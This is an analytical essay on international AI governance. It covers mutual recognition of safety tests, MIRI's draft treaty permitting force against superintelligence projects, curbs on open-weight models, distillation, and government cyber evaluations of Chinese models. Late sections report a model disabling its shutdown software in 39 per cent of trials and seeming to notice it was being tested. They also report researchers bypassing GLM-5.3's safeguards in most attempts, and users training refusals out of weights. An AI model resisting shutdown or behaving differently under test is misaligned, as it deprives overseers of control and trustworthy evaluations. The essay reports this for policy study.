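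An assessment also has to identify what the laboratory tested. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if even one number in them changes. The fingerprint does not cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, which can make the same weights much safer or more dangerous, so the report must record those too. Developers update their products often, and repeating every test each time would be impractical, so the agreement would have to list the changes that require new tests, such as further training, access to new tools or the removal of a safeguard.

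If country B is to rely on country A's safety assessment, B's assessors need enough access to check A's work. If they receive only transcripts, they can check the scoring but cannot tell whether the testing laboratory left out difficult questions or failed to draw out the model's full capabilities. They should be able to rerun a sample of the tests and add some of their own. The developer should not be able to cut off their access because it dislikes the findings.

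Visiting assessors could work on country A's secure computers and take away scores, but not the model's weights or its most dangerous answers. This would protect developers' secrets and avoid spreading instructions for an attack. The medicines agreement needed a similar safeguard. In August 2017 the EU and the FDA completed a confidentiality arrangement that let the FDA share inspection reports without redacting companies' trade secrets.

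B must also keep the right to suspend recognition. If the EU had had to wait for the FAA to act in March 2019, the 737 MAX would have kept flying in Europe longer. But a government could abuse this right to protect its own companies, or act without publishing its reasons, as the United States did over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An agreement could allow immediate suspension in an emergency, but require the government to send its evidence to the other members within days and have the suspension expire unless the government renews it.

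### Trust between rivals

Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) propose a system of this kind, called "mutual safety assurances", in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. They wrote the paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative after it convened experts to discuss a planned British law. They argue that Britain has to protect itself from foreign models but would overreach if it tried to police every foreign developer. In their view, it should rely on credible foreign regulators where it can, and keep the power to act directly in emergencies against companies whose systems could do substantial and foreseeable harm in Britain.

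The proposal also includes free evaluations and safety certificates for developers of open-weight models, who would otherwise have little reason to take part. Caputo and colleagues accept that no state can create the system alone. Britain has not built its own part. According to Schwab and colleagues, its AI Security Institute still had no statutory mandate in 2026 and tested only models that companies chose to submit.

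States may not trust their rivals' tests. Leniency and espionage are risks, as they are when countries are certified, and a government might also hide a dangerous ability that its army wants to use. These doubts seem hard to overcome even in aviation, where the standards are old and detailed. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, but the European regulator was still doing its own review in 2025.

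The objection is strong against accepting a rival's approval or judging its rules equivalent, but weaker against accepting the results of tests that others can repeat. The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so American officials can test those models on their own computers. In September 2025, they published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. They did not need to trust a Chinese laboratory, but they could test the models only after release, too late to prevent it.

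Chinese testers cannot download the best American models because the weights are secret. If the two countries exchanged access before release, Chinese testers would gain access they cannot get now, while American testers would see Chinese models a few weeks or months earlier. The US government may consider that a poor trade. An easier first step would be for both governments to test the same published model and compare their results. This would reveal no secrets and would show each government how far it could rely on the other's testing laboratories.

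## What can members do about refusals and openly released models?

Market rules, chip licences and shared tests put pressure on states and developers that want something from the members. A state with its own chips and a large home market can refuse the members' terms altogether. A developer can also publish a dangerous model before any agreement is in place, and the copies cannot be recovered through a later one.

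### A treaty aimed at states outside it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would allow chip sales only to its parties, also sets out what they could do to a state that refuses to join. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published it in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

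The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council. The Council would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto, and they could admit other powerful states later. It would oversee a technical body that tracks chips, inspects data centres and sets limits on training and research. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and any amendment it adopted would bind all parties. The Council's members would pay for the regular budget.

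None of the draft's 15 articles explains how a state joins, whether through an entry test, signature or ratification. The researchers assume that nearly every state would join once the two leading powers had agreed, either to gain security and access to AI or because of sanctions. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign alongside China, they suggest a separate arrangement like the one under which it already admits nuclear inspectors.

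A state that joined would have to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, the state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it continuously. It would also have to restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, and open suspected sites to inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

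States outside the agreement would face restrictions from the start. Parties would normally refuse to sell these states AI chips or the machines that make them. Sellers would need the technical body's permission to supply even other modern chips, including the kind found in phones and laptops. A non-party could still rent monitored AI chips in a member state, though the researchers suggest that the parties could end these rentals too.

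If these measures failed, Article XII would allow force. A party with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, or was about to, could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. The target could be a party, a non-party or a private group. The attacker would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but could skip them in an emergency. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat ended. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

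Under Article II, the parties must assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. A country that stayed out of the agreement and trained a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 could therefore become a target for attack, even if it only wanted to improve a translation service. The attacker would not need a vote beforehand, since the Council would review the attack afterwards.

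Leaving would not free a state from any of this. The state would have to give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke proposes, and remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The parties could still use force against it after it left.

### The case for the draft, and the objections

MIRI's researchers think a partial agreement would only delay the danger. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries a couple of years before someone else did. Since they believe one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, they conclude that the parties must be able to stop outsiders. They write openly about force because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because a written rule can also limit when force is used. In a reply to critics, MIRI adds that the agreement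 could work without every state joining, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access.

A reader who thinks extinction very unlikely will find the remedy far out of proportion to the risk, while one who accepts even the 10 per cent risk that the researchers mention may not.

The draft is legally weak because it claims authority over states that never agreed to it. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The draft cites Article 51, but training a model is not an armed attack. The parties' promise not to retaliate would not bind the target or its allies, and the Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict.

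The United States and China would also escape the controls they imposed on others. The Council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Either could also block a finding that it had attacked someone without good reason. The researchers answer that the arrangement reflects who holds power, and that the two governments would watch each other with their own intelligence services. That might satisfy those governments, but it offers countries such as India or Brazil very little.

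Force could start a wider war. Intelligence about what happens inside a data centre is often uncertain, and the target may have nuclear weapons or an ally that does. A government that feared an attack would also have a reason to hide its chips. The researchers treat force as a last resort and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They accept, however, that precedents show only that states will take such measures, not that the measures work. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

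Enforcing the limits would be hard even if both great powers took part. The researchers think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. After three more years at that pace, the same 16 chips could match today's two-year run in about four weeks. The draft therefore restricts research, which would require governments to police what scientists work on as well as what they buy.

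The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research, so inspectors can focus on training and let people keep running old models. This assumption is weaker than it was in 2025 because developers now let their models write code and start training runs. The researchers concede that no government was ready for such an agreement, and they sketch earlier stages. The first would include a joint American and Chinese declaration and some information sharing, and the second would add secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs.

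A milder regime could use the chip restrictions and shared intelligence without the use of force, which might be enough against a small holdout. But neither version offers a way to handle a refusal by the United States or China.

### Who can still be bound after a model is published

The draft accepts that people will keep using open-weight models already in circulation, and limits only large-scale further training of them. Market regulators have the same problem, since ordering a model's withdrawal doesn't remove existing copies. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* explains that users can also remove a released model's safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private systems. Altered versions multiply quickly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reported in March that the sharing platform Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived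 from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Governments can still regulate the companies through which most people reach a model.

| Company | What a government could require | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that host model files | Remove a listed model | Existing copies and foreign sites |
| Cloud providers | Refuse to run the model, or run it only with safeguards | Users with their own hardware |
| App stores | Remove apps that use the model | Websites and the weights themselves |
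| Companies that build on the model | Name the model and test the finished product | Private users, and sellers with no business in the country |

A host can compare each file's digital fingerprint with a list of banned models, but altered versions have new fingerprints and would be harder to catch. Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, because few people own enough chips to run them. A provider that offers the model as a service knows what it is running, while one that only rents out machines may not. App stores control only the easiest way to reach a model, as the DeepSeek case in South Korea showed.

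Companies that build on a model are probably the best target for rules, since they have customers and assets to lose and can often switch to another model. Together, these rules could prevent many accidents but would do much less against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one copy and enough chips to run it.

So far governments have mostly restricted their own use. Taiwan, Australia and Texas banned DeepSeek from official systems or devices in early 2025, mainly because they worried about sensitive data reaching China. Banning DeepSeek's app addresses that concern, but it does not make the model safer for the businesses and private users who can still run it.

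In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, which it said no American open-weight model matched at a competitive price. The report compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. A model should be much easier to replace than a phone network, but a company first has to know which model it is using. The committee's recommendations include finding out which models are in use and building an American alternative.

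### Testing a model without its developer

Governments can test an openly released model without its developer's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing institute, published its latest such assessment on 17 September 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The assessment covered the hacking skills of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad). CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times).

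CAISI gave a detailed account of its methods when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, the model received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and had to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2. The most serious attacks let an intruder run any code on the victim's machine. The best models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, but Kimi K3 never did.

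The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

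The simulated network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately included a route, so success there is weak evidence that the model could break into a well-guarded bank. One success in ten is still worrying, because an attacker can try again. Ten attempts are too few to establish the true success rate, but if it were 10 per cent and each attempt were independent, 22 attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

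The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it overstates the gap in what an ordinary attacker can get from them, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from the browser test alone.

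Estimates of how far a model lags vary with the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but on long attacks it matched only one from November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's general abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI separately put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, a worse result than DeepSeek's own report suggested. Some of CAISI's tests were private, which keeps developers from preparing for them but also keeps outsiders from checking them.

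Chinese developers also have some reason to doubt CAISI's neutrality, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports and helps American companies sell AI abroad. Findings from other governments help address that doubt. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

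Such tests can sometimes be finished before the weights are published. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the two institutes released their results on 23 July. Four days is enough time to warn hospitals and banks, but hardly enough to persuade a developer to change its plans, and neither institute could have ordered Moonshot to wait. A longer gap between the online launch and the publication of the weights would make outside tests much more useful, and developers could agree to one without revealing their secrets.

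### Distillation

Members could try to keep outsiders away from their best models, but outsiders can still use distillation to train their own models on those models' answers. A developer needs only accounts that can query the stronger model, and may be able to get them through intermediaries in countries the supplier serves.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

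Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters cites an American official who says the US government considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

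Zhipu's account of GLM-5.3 somewhat supports the second view. The company says it kept GLM-5.2's base model and trained it for longer in more varied task environments, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. But this does not settle the matter, because that training could have included answers from another company's model.

Distillation weakens a ban on access to models much more than a ban on chips, because the follower still needs chips to train and run its own model. The follower also cannot copy a model that the leader keeps in-house, and copying alone will not put it ahead. Excluding outsiders from models can therefore delay them, but probably by months rather than years. To gain more time, suppliers would have to identify their customers and look for suspicious bulk use. Strict checks would burden honest foreign customers,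 whose goodwill members need if they want those customers' governments to join.

### Safety practices inside China

Chinese developers have accepted some safety duties at home that they did not accept abroad. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and to test their models for dangers. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had signed the Seoul commitments.

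Outsiders can check very little of what followed. Colville finds in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Zhipu published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. American law does not generally require public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily disclosed several incidents.

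Some independent testing now happens in China. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public service, with no money or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests. It still disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of trials when warned that it was about to be shut down, but in only 2 per cent when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in normal use.

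Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing. It trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. Yet Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive tasks that the security firm Irregular tried.

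Part of the problem is that request screening and user verification normally run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to downloaded copies. Only the training to refuse stays in the weights, and users can train it away. Zhipu had adopted practices that suit an online service, but it published the model in a form that made most of them optional.

China could close this gap without joining any foreign arrangement. It already requires many AI services to pass a security assessment before they reach the public, and it could require a test for dangerous abilities before a developer publishes a model's weights. Other countries would benefit immediately. But the House Homeland Security Committee found that the Chinese government supports open release as a way to spread its companies' technology, and a rule that held back the strongest models would conflict with that aim.
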